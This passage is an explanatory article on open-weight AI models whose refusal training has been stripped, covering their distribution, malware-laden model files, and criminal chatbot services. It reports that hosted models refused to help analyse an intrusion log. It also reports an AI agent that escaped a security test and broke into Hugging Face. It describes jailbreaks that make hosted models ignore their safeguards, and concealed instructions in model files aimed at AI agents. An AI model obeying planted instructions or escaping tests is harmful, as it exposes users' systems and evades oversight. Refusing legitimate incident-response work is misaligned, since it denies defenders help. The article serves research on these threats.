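# Misuse of open-weight AI models with their safeguards removed

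## Open-weight models and the safeguards they ship with

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone with enough computing power can then run, study and change the model. Developers usually train these models to decline harmful requests, but a user who can change the weights can also undo that training. The result is a stripped model, a copy that no longer refuses, which people often share or sell as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The worry is that people with hostile aims can run such copies on their own machines, where no company can watch them or cut them off, and use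 them to write malicious code or plan attacks.

### What publishing the weights allows

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of weights, which determine what the program produces from a given input. Training, the expensive part, adjusts the weights repeatedly on examples until the outputs become useful. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Copying the finished weights costs little more than a download.

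Many people call these models "open source", which *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) describes as imprecise shorthand. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) explains that open source properly means releasing the training data and code as well as the weights. Hardly any prominent release includes all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the formal definition. Without the training data, outsiders cannot look up what dangerous material a model was trained on and have to test the model to find out. Weights also come with licences, and some of these, such as the one for Meta's Llama models, forbid certain uses. Courts have hardly tested these licences, and a contract does little to deter someone who is already planning a crime.

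The developer of a hosted product keeps the model's weights on its own machines. Customers send requests through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software send requests. An inference provider hosts open-weight models in a similar way, running them on its own machines and selling access to them. Its customers never handle the weights. The provider can see and refuse their requests, though it may have had no part in making the model.

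One model can reach users by all of these routes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 to customers as a hosted product on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Any company with the hardware could then run it too, though the licence calls for larger inference services to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot can still sell access and subscriptions, which is one of the ways a developer earns money after giving the weights away, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

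As Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But much smaller models are also capable. Mozilla reports that on one composite of benchmarks in September 2026, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics card scored twenty-three points below. For open-weight models of any size, Mozilla put the lag behind the best closed models at about four months, shorter than the "less than one year" that Bengio and colleagues gave in February. That lag is an average, and the gap is wide on some tasks. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens (word fragments), Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

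### Safeguards inside the file and around it

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Human evaluators rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more answers like the ones they rated well. Developers also devise attacks to draw out harmful answers, then train the model to resist them. Both methods change the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights also gets the refusal training.

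Other safeguards are outside the model. An external filter is a program that checks requests or answers and can block them. Hosted products add accounts, which give the company some information about who is asking, and monitoring, which lets staff spot a pattern of abuse and close the account behind it. None of these safeguards are part of the weights. A developer can publish a filter with the model, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this can be very valuable. But a user who downloads both can run the model without the filter.

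The developer of a hosted product can also withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads of the model a month.

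Removing safeguards can mean simply running the model without the outer layer. It can also mean changing the model itself, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data) until it stops refusing, or by editing its weights directly to the same effect. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team from the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and found all of them vulnerable to tampering. Work on safeguards that would survive tampering is still immature.

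### Refusing and knowing

Removing a model's safeguards is useful to an attacker only because the model's refusals are separate from its knowledge. A model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, the first and most costly stage, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. It learns to refuse in lighter training afterwards. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it hard to remove knowledge from a model that has already learned it. Refusals are far easier to remove, and removing them leaves most of the knowledge intact.

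Hadley, who directs the counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits how much help it could give, from its disposition, which determines how much of that help a user gets. In a pilot, his organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, each a single question with no follow-up. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from an openly harmful purpose to research, the share of requests complied with rose from 17 to 42 percent, even though the models' capability was the same. Two models whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests in the same pilot.

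A refusal rate near zero does not establish how dangerous a model is, because a model that complies may still answer wrongly, and removing its safeguards can itself make its answers worse. Assessing the danger requires knowing the model's uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with it than with the other sources open to them, such as a search engine.

Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds to what is already available, including older models. It can be low even when uplift is high. For example, a new model stripped of its safeguards might help a novice far more than a web search would, but add little risk because an equally capable stripped model has been online for months. Bengio and colleagues see a weakness in judging each release this way, because a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

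### Who uses stripped models

Nobody knows how many people use models with their safeguards removed for any given purpose. The models run on people's own computers, even offline, so the developers have no record of the requests. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and a good deal of it is in the Michigan Public article.

Some users of abliterated models are hobbyists. Several X users said they had used the models to generate pornography. Others are tired of chatbots that refuse innocuous requests, or object to refusals on principle. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards complained to NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate.

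Researchers and security testers have more practical reasons. Anyone who studies attacks eventually needs a model to produce one, and hosted products tend to refuse. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who work on defence, but academics who study offence find it much harder to get. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said law enforcement may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

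The same reporting also describes a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing them.

There is less evidence about state hackers. Bengio and colleagues say in general terms that groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations, based on analyses by AI companies. Those companies have the best view of activity on their own hosted products, so their analyses would tend to miss a group that runs a model without safeguards on its own servers. Such a group also has engineers who could remove the safeguards themselves, so easy access to ready-made copies probably matters much less to it than to a small-time fraudster.

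Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit. The claim may have been a boast. Hadley thinks stripped models suit violent extremists unusually well, because terrorists have tended to favour cheap, simple technology, and a model on private hardware leaves no account or log with any company. His organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths, though that tally covers AI tools in general. Some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful praise, and Hunter fears what this could do to a person who has nobody else to talk to.

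### Why organisations want open weights

Many people with no interest in misusing open-weight models use them for ordinary work. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. One reason is cost. The best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on the benchmark composite, at 60% of the price. Another is privacy, since an organisation that runs the model itself need not send patient notes or legal drafts to anyone else's server. Hadley, though alarmed about models with their safeguards removed, adds regulatory compliance and sovereignty to the list. States that will never have a leading AI laboratory can run a capable system on their own infrastructure, under their own law.

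Publishing the weights also lets people adapt models to needs that no large company serves. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Researchers can study the weights themselves, and the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Lambert, who builds open models, also cites a political motive, distrust of leaving so powerful a technology in the hands of a few companies. However, open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones in Mozilla's survey, which Mozilla blames on the tooling around them.

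A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates several of these reasons. The intruder was an AI agent, later traced to an experimental OpenAI model that had broken out of a security test, and it left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff first tried to analyse the log with hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines, so the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's systems. The company does not describe the model as having had its safeguards removed, and it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted products.

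### The precedent of image models

The best-documented misuse of modified open-weight models involves images. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and Casper and colleagues say the same. People have therefore already taken published weights, adapted them to a serious crime and passed them on. It is less certain how far this precedent applies to text and code, because an abusive image does harm as soon as it exists, while malicious code still has to get into a defended network, and a person with instructions for a weapon still has to understand them, find the materials and make the weapon.

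## How stripped models are made, copied and distributed

Most stripped models circulate openly. Anyone can download thousands of them from Hugging Face, alongside the ordinary versions, though Representative Andy Ogles said such software was readily available on "kind of the black market". Michigan Public reported his remark, which followed a demonstration of some stripped models by researchers to members of Congress in April 2026. Usually, a developer releases a model's weights, someone removes the refusals, and other people compress the result so that it runs on a laptop. Users and programmers who build applications on the model then download it from registries, which are websites that store models.

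10a Labs, an AI security company, published the most detailed study of this chain, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and crawled everything that 15 known, prolific producers had published. They covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold a model's files). OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the candidates and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. It labelled 3,471 as stripped originals and 8,164 as repackaged copies, which are compressed or converted versions of stripped models. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets for removing safeguards. Nobody checked these labels by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often the classifier was wrong, so the totals are approximate.

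### From a release to a stripped original

People mostly strip models that are already popular. In the 10a Labs data, 57% of the modified models derive from Western releases, above all Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, mainly Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this to availability, since Qwen is widely used for other purposes too. People also favour small models. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Much of the supply is therefore considerably less capable than the best open-weight models.

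Stripping a model costs very little compared with training one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for under $200. The work still took some knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when a free tool automated it. Producers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts producing them also grew, from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

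The tool probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Of the 338 new originals a month in early 2026, 10a Labs attributes 54% to the tool. That would leave about 155 a month made by other methods, well above the old rate of 89. However, about a fifth of all the originals show no sign of the method used, and the tool may account for some of those. The tool does seem to have kept people producing models. Just under half of its users published only one, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

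The "uncensored" label is mostly accurate. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of them on average, while five unmodified models complied with 19.2%. Size made no consistent difference, and a model with 14 billion parameters complied more often than several much larger ones. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, but the study did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

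### Repackaging for ordinary computers

A newly stripped model is often too large for the computers of the people who want it. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, which take up roughly 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits shrinks the file to about 4 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Software for home computers also requires particular file formats, so someone has to convert the model as well as compress it.

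The people who repackage stripped models are mostly not the ones who strip them. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that repackage stripped models, and only 24% of the producers also did so. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Repackagers take models that producers have posted publicly, and some repackage models on request. The largest runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions.

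Production of stripped models is spread widely, and 61% of producers have published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies, and the largest made 2,905. Repackagers differ in how much they focus on stripped models. The second-largest account chose models by looking for words associated with uncensoring. The third-largest belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of which appear in this dataset as stripped models. Another active group converts models for Apple computers, and stripped models make up 45% of its output.

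It is harder to tell how much people use the copies. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of tracked downloads. The download share is probably too low, so it is weak evidence that most users prefer the full-size files. Sokhansanj treated a repository as uncompressed if its description did not mention compression, yet the account that 10a Labs lists as the largest repackager alone had 21.5% of all tracked downloads. Hugging Face's figures also leave out copies that people download from other registries.

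### Registries and applications

Hugging Face is the main registry, but smaller platforms often copy its models to fill out their own catalogues. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched five other platforms for the 11,598 uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face and found a third of them on at least one. They found 1,670 on ModelScope, a Chinese platform that Sokhansanj had set aside partly because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there.

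Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, can install a model from its own registry with a single command. A programmer who builds an application on a raw file from Hugging Face has to find a version that fits the user's computer and explain to every user how to set it up. If a registry has a ready-made copy, one line of instructions is enough. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, that use or recommend a stripped model. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of them, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. One family of stripped models powers 30% of the projects, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in Ollama's registry.

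The timing fits this explanation. Programmers created about 30 such projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, while Ollama's registry was maturing and several months before the tool multiplied the number of stripped originals. A programmer who already has a stripped model that installs easily gains little from having many more to choose from. But the evidence is only that these changes happened at about the same time, and 10a Labs did not compare these projects with ordinary AI applications, which may also have multiplied over those months for other reasons.

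10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they are intended for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the missing safeguards. It called the other 75% ambiguous. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and programs that process documents make up 16% each. Only nine projects are dedicated malware generators. GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) all the applications about 11,600 times, an average of seven each, so most probably have few users.

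Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals spent seven days reading 1,045 GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these malicious, about 6%, all for explicit or offensive role-play and storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler. They considered most of the rest benign. Their data are older and were sorted by people, which may explain some of the gap, but differences in definitions probably explain more. An attacker and a firm hired to test a network can use the same kind of program to probe it for weaknesses, and the code often looks the same. The 25% is best read as a rough estimate of how many programs advertise a harmful purpose, rather than how many people use them for harm.

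Businesses also use these models. One commercial AI service commissioned a stripped model from a well-known producer, and volunteers then made 73 repackaged copies of it. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on uncensored open models, mostly for erotic role-play. Some of the same models also power services advertised to criminals. About a quarter of the models in the web applications had licences that forbid commercial use, which suggests that these licences are a weak deterrent.

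### What one takedown removes

If Hugging Face deletes a stripped original, the repackaged copies under other people's accounts remain. They keep working because each contains a full set of weights in compressed form. The 10a Labs figures show 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original.

Takedowns achieve even less against the most popular producers. One account published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them, more than nine per original. Closing that account would remove fewer than one in ten of the roughly 2,000 repositories that hold its work. Without this account, the average falls to about 1.9 copies per original. Some originals presumably have no copies, and deleting one of those would keep it from anyone who had not already downloaded it.

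10a Labs calls the repackaging tier "the ecosystem's narrowest point" because of these numbers. Closing the three largest repackagers' accounts would remove more than 4,200 copies, while closing the accounts of all of the roughly 640 producers with a single stripped model would remove only one original each.

If the largest repackaging accounts vanished, others could take over much of their work. Repackaging is not a rare skill, and Lin and colleagues mention that Hugging Face itself offers a service for converting models. The second-largest repackager's profile and its 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. According to 10a Labs, the models continue to circulate as downstream copies, though it does not say how many. Action against repackagers might therefore make stripped models less convenient to get for a while, but it seems unlikely to make them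 scarce. In the meantime, many people who want ordinary models for their laptops would lose a useful service. The findings on applications suggest that the registry listings that make a model easy to install may be a more promising place to intervene, since a single family of models supplies almost a third of the applications.

The convenience of ready-made stripped models matters. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which quotes Woodward, reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face took down one stripped model marketed for cyberattacks, while others by the same maker stayed up.

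Some copies are already beyond any registry's control. A December 2026 post on the Korean PyTorch forum describes a members-only archive whose users store models on their own computers and exchange them directly. On November 30 its catalogue listed 33 items, 23 of them stripped models. Members earn extra credit for sharing a model that has only one copy left. For now the archive is a precaution, since all the source repositories in its catalogue were still on Hugging Face on December 1.

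### Why the counts differ

Published totals for stripped models range from a few thousand to more than twelve thousand, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

| Study | Data up to | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Originals, copies and base models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Originals and copies that matched a list of keywords |
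| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies, 547 blends and 178 datasets |

Sokhansanj searched model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". This search misses models whose makers don't advertise that they removed the safeguards. It can also pick up models that nobody stripped, because the search terms included "roleplay".

Lin and colleagues tried to find uncensored models that aren't advertised as such. They mapped which models and datasets derive from which others, labelled some of them from their descriptions, and trained a program to infer the rest. A model fine-tuned on data full of harmful answers, for example, is probably uncensored even if it isn't described that way on its page. The researchers then tested 84 of the models and confirmed that all were uncensored.

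However, their definition covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models straight from pre-training. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is the first model from the French company Mistral, which released it without any moderation, so nobody had to strip it. Compressed copies also make up 74.5% of the list. The total of 11,598 is therefore a poor guide to how many models people have stripped. The best available figure is the 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs study, though some of those are differently modified versions of the same release.

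The press figures of 6,000 to 6,500 in mid-2026 are lower than the 10a Labs total because they count only models with certain tags.

Downloads are a better but imperfect measure of scale. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million across the whole collection, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. Models from five accounts made up 60.6% of the collection's downloads. Hugging Face does not report how many people downloaded a model, and someone who runs one on a new cloud server each day may download it every time.

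### Malware aimed at the users themselves

People who download stripped models have to trust whoever modified them, and in November 2026 some of them downloaded malware. Most repackaged copies use the GGUF file format. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, all offering "uncensored" models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims in the title is a count of downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that the number of people affected may be lower.

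Two of the models came with a hidden Windows program that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. The uploader had attached it to the end of the model file, where the software for running models ignores it, so the model worked normally. A few days later the uploader changed the file's built-in instructions so that the model began every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it unpacked and started the program. Merely loading the model did no harm. The other three models, from a different uploader, had concealed instructions to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents that can run commands on a computer.

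*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Windows program could steal saved passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, and spy through the webcam. Nobody knows how many computers it infected. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but, as happens with stripped models, a copy remained available elsewhere. Ollama's registry still had an identical copy of one file, with 173 downloads.

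Five repositories amount to fewer than one for every two thousand of the 12,360 stripped models that 10a Labs had counted by March. But the scan looked for particular ways of hiding malware and may have missed others. According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's own virus scanner covers only files under 2 gigabytes, which excludes many compressed models. The uploader of the Windows program seems to have planned to continue, having already created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected developers to release.

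## AI services sold to criminals

Criminals who don't want to install a free model with its safeguards removed can pay for a chatbot that its seller says will refuse no request. Sellers have offered such services on hacking forums since 2023, usually by monthly subscription and for cryptocurrency. Many advertise their own model built for crime. Researchers who examined the services found that most ran on hosted products such as ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, with instructions added to get around the safeguards. A smaller number ran on open-weight models, and some sellers took the money without providing a service.

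### WormGPT and the sellers who reused its name

WormGPT, the service that made this market famous, lasted about two months. Its developer announced it on a hacking forum in March 2023 and released it in June, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the developer claimed to have fine-tuned the model on malware. GPT-J came out before developers routinely trained models to refuse, so it probably had few safeguards to remove. On August 8, 2023, the journalist Brian Krebs published the developer's identity, and WormGPT's makers closed it the same day, citing the publicity.

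Other sellers took the WormGPT name because it was by then worth money. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a January 2026 review for the security company Trend Micro, Ciancaglini and Sancho think it very unlikely that any of the newer WormGPTs descend from the original. One operation with a similar name was seeking investment and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure the reviewers doubt.

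Simonovich says the original cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for about €5,000. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* gives the same figures as typical prices for its successors. Later sellers charged less. Unit 42 found a "WormGPT 4" on sale from about September 27, 2025, for $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. The lifetime price was only $45 more than the annual one, which suggests that the seller did not expect many renewals. By mid-2026 another copycat cost $15 or $50 a month, according to ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*.

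New services kept appearing in 2026, marketed like ordinary software. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes one of them. According to Paubox, its prices start at $8, with a free trial and several subscription levels. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found another on a hacking forum in September. Its seller pitched it as a replacement for tricking ChatGPT or Claude.

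### Four ways to get the model

Sellers can get an unmoderated model in four ways. They can train one from scratch, which costs an estimated tens of millions of dollars (Simonovich, 2025, *Uncovering Nytheon AI*). They can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves or download a copy that already has them removed. They can leave an open-weight model's weights unchanged and put hostile instructions before every conversation. Or they can resell a hosted product, sending it each customer's request along with a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its refusal training. This kind of reseller supplies little more than a website, the jailbreak and a paid account.

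The main academic study of the market, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found that sellers mostly resold access to commercial models. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums up to October 2023. Only 25 listings advertised AI services, and these covered 14 different services. The researchers obtained working samples of nine, two of them free, and identified the model behind seven by reading the code, watching network traffic or comparing the answers with those of six candidate models. Six of the seven used OpenAI models, and one used a version of Meta's Llama with its safeguards removed. The other two of the nine relied on jailbreaks. The researchers also found 198 malicious chatbots on two ordinary websites where anyone can build a chatbot on an existing model. All but two of these used hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

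The paper reports that sellers often use "uncensored" models, but its definition includes two older OpenAI models that had weak safeguards and were not open-weight. Customers could reach those two models only through OpenAI, and three of the services stopped working when OpenAI retired them in January 2024.

Simonovich, of Cato, gained access to two later WormGPTs and used jailbreaks to make them disclose their instructions. The first, advertised in February 2025, was xAI's hosted Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The second, from October 2024, ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. Its instructions told the model not to answer as the standard Mixtral would, which an operator would have little reason to write for any other model. This is stronger evidence than a chatbot's answers about its own identity, which are often wrong. Simonovich concludes that neither seller had built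 a new model, and suggests that someone fine-tuned the Mixtral version on criminal material, but gives no direct evidence of the fine-tuning.

Xanthorox went on open sale in February 2025 for $300 a month. Its developer said that it used custom-built models on private servers and depended on no outside company. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, a Trend Micro study by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, found that the service's instructions contained a jailbreak, which would be odd on a model that the developer controlled. The service also repeatedly identified itself as Google's hosted Gemini Pro. Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in breach of its rules, so the claim to independence was false.

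In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown examined the code of a chatbot marketed to criminals and found that it used Grok for most of its work, Anthropic's Claude for long documents, and Llama for some other tasks. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the service appears in Google searches and has five published price levels.

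Some sellers offer access to commercial AI services instead of a chatbot of their own. Sophos has seen forum users offer keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and ReliaQuest describes a trade in accounts that AI companies reserve for vetted security teams. The models are designed to refuse fewer requests from these accounts. One seller first asked $140 for an account and later up to $600. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were real.

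The clearest case of a service built on open weights is Nytheon AI, which Simonovich examined in 2025. Its operators collected compressed versions of six published models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others, and gave each a job such as writing code, translating or reading images. Five ran under the same long set of instructions to comply with illegal requests. The operators kept the sixth, an almost unmodified Llama, for when they wanted to look legitimate. The largest model had about 21 billion parameters, so all were small by the standards of 2026. Simonovich notes that all of this was available free elsewhere, and that the operators' contribution was to choose the models and put them behind one convenient website.

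| Way of getting the model | Documented examples | How common among services |
|---|---|---|
| Training one from scratch | None in these studies | Often advertised |
| Modifying an open-weight model | The original WormGPT, by its developer's account; Nytheon AI; one of seven services that Lin and colleagues identified | A minority |
| Running an open-weight model under hostile instructions | The Mixtral WormGPT; Nytheon AI, in combination with modified models | A minority |
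| Reselling a hosted model | The Grok WormGPT; Xanthorox; six of the seven services that Lin and colleagues identified | The most common |

Surveys of the market agree with the table. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure, and Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) likewise describes jailbroken commercial services and repackaged open models. However, few services have been examined closely, and the models behind some remain unidentified. For example, the sellers of WormGPT 4 would not tell Unit 42 whether they had trained a model or jailbroken one.

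Unit 42 classed WormGPT 4 and a free tool as purpose-built malicious models. The free tool's author also described it that way, but Ciancaglini and Sancho report that it passes requests to commercial models, including Gemini and DeepSeek. A seller's account of a model's origin is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked which model the service uses.

### What the buyers get

Lin and colleagues tested their nine samples with 31 requests for malicious code, phishing emails (which trick people into giving away passwords or money) and fake websites. They made each request three times. In the best service, 67% of the answers to coding requests contained a program that compiled, meaning it was at least valid code, compared with 5% in the worst. Two security professionals then read 30 programs that had compiled and escaped detection by virus scanners, and judged 26 malicious.

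The services did much worse at attacking a particular target. The researchers asked for programs to exploit two known flaws in a real piece of software and ran the 22 that compiled, but none worked. Most only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. A few attacks of the same general types succeeded against a deliberately vulnerable training platform.

The services' phishing was also weaker than advertised. In a survey of 83 people, participants correctly identified 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails written by people before such chatbots existed. For fake websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The AI-written emails tended to demand urgent action on an account, which made readers suspicious, while many of the older ones tried to start a conversation or pointed to an attached invoice. The survey left out sender addresses and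 links, and participants also suspected over a third of the genuine emails, so it measures the quality of the text better than how well a real campaign would work.

More expensive services did not perform better. One that cost $120 a month performed worse than another that sold for $10. Publicly known jailbreaks could produce output very similar to the paid services' output, so some customers were paying for something they could have copied from a website. The free chatbots often inherited the safeguards of their underlying models. When asked for phishing sites, they refused on ethical grounds about half the time.

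These results come from 2023 models, and today's models write far better code. Sancho and colleagues had better results from Xanthorox, which wrote clear, working code for running a hidden attack program and for disguising JavaScript, with instructions a beginner could follow. But it could not search the web, did not know of fairly recent software flaws and had no stolen data to offer. Its fine-tuning seemed only to remove refusals and add a flirtatious persona. The researchers called it "somewhat underwhelming", though still useful to criminals.

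Unit 42 obtained a working script from WormGPT 4 that encrypted a computer's PDF files. It took this as proof that novices could now launch attacks that once required expertise, though it described the script as rudimentary in its own captions. Encrypting files is only one stage of a ransomware attack, and the script doesn't get the attacker into the victim's network. Neither Unit 42 nor Trend Micro compared customers of these services with people using free tools, so their tests show that the services can produce malicious code, but not how much more their customers can do as a result.

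### Sellers who cheat their customers

Lin and colleagues paid for access to ten services. They received working samples of seven, but the other three, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, were scams that delivered nothing. Forum users complained of similar losses. The seller of another service grew suspicious of the researchers' questions and refused to deal with them.

Researchers at Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, negotiated at length for access to FraudGPT and received a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for more cryptocurrency in exchange for software to break through the login page of the seller's own site. Other victims confirmed that the same person had cheated them.

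Lin and colleagues traced 84 cryptocurrency payments to WormGPT, worth $28,325 in total, between July 20 and September 12, 2023. They call this a "staggering" sum for two months. The payments show that buyers existed, but they are weak evidence of how many ever used a working chatbot, because some sellers of such services defraud their customers.

A milder form of cheating is to sell an ordinary model as a special one for hacking. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), a December 1 article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that sellers on the dark web are doing this. Experts told the paper that buyers were overpaying for models with their normal safeguards. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as disposable labels, but accepts that some do provide an unmoderated model.

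### How far to trust the market reports

Security companies wrote most of this literature, and they sell protection against the threat they describe. Cato's reports end by recommending Cato's products, and Trend Micro's study of Xanthorox mentions a filter that the company sells to AI providers. Their technical findings can still be right. The Xanthorox study is persuasive partly because it found a weaker product than the publicity had suggested, a finding less useful for marketing than a serious threat would have been. The broader claims that cybercrime now takes far less skill deserve more doubt.

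Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, found 1,486 posts about AI tools on underground channels in February 2026, up from 38 two months earlier, according to CSO Online (2026). The total also includes tools for identity fraud, and one seller can post the same offer many times. One vendor accounted for 11 of the 25 listings that Lin and colleagues found. The increase probably reflects a burst of advertising more than a matching growth in customers.

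Lin and colleagues also compared their samples of the services' output with 71 real phishing emails and over 36,000 phishing web pages, and found no close match. This is only weak evidence that criminals aren't using the output, because a model can answer the same request differently each time and the collection of emails was very small.

### Paying or downloading

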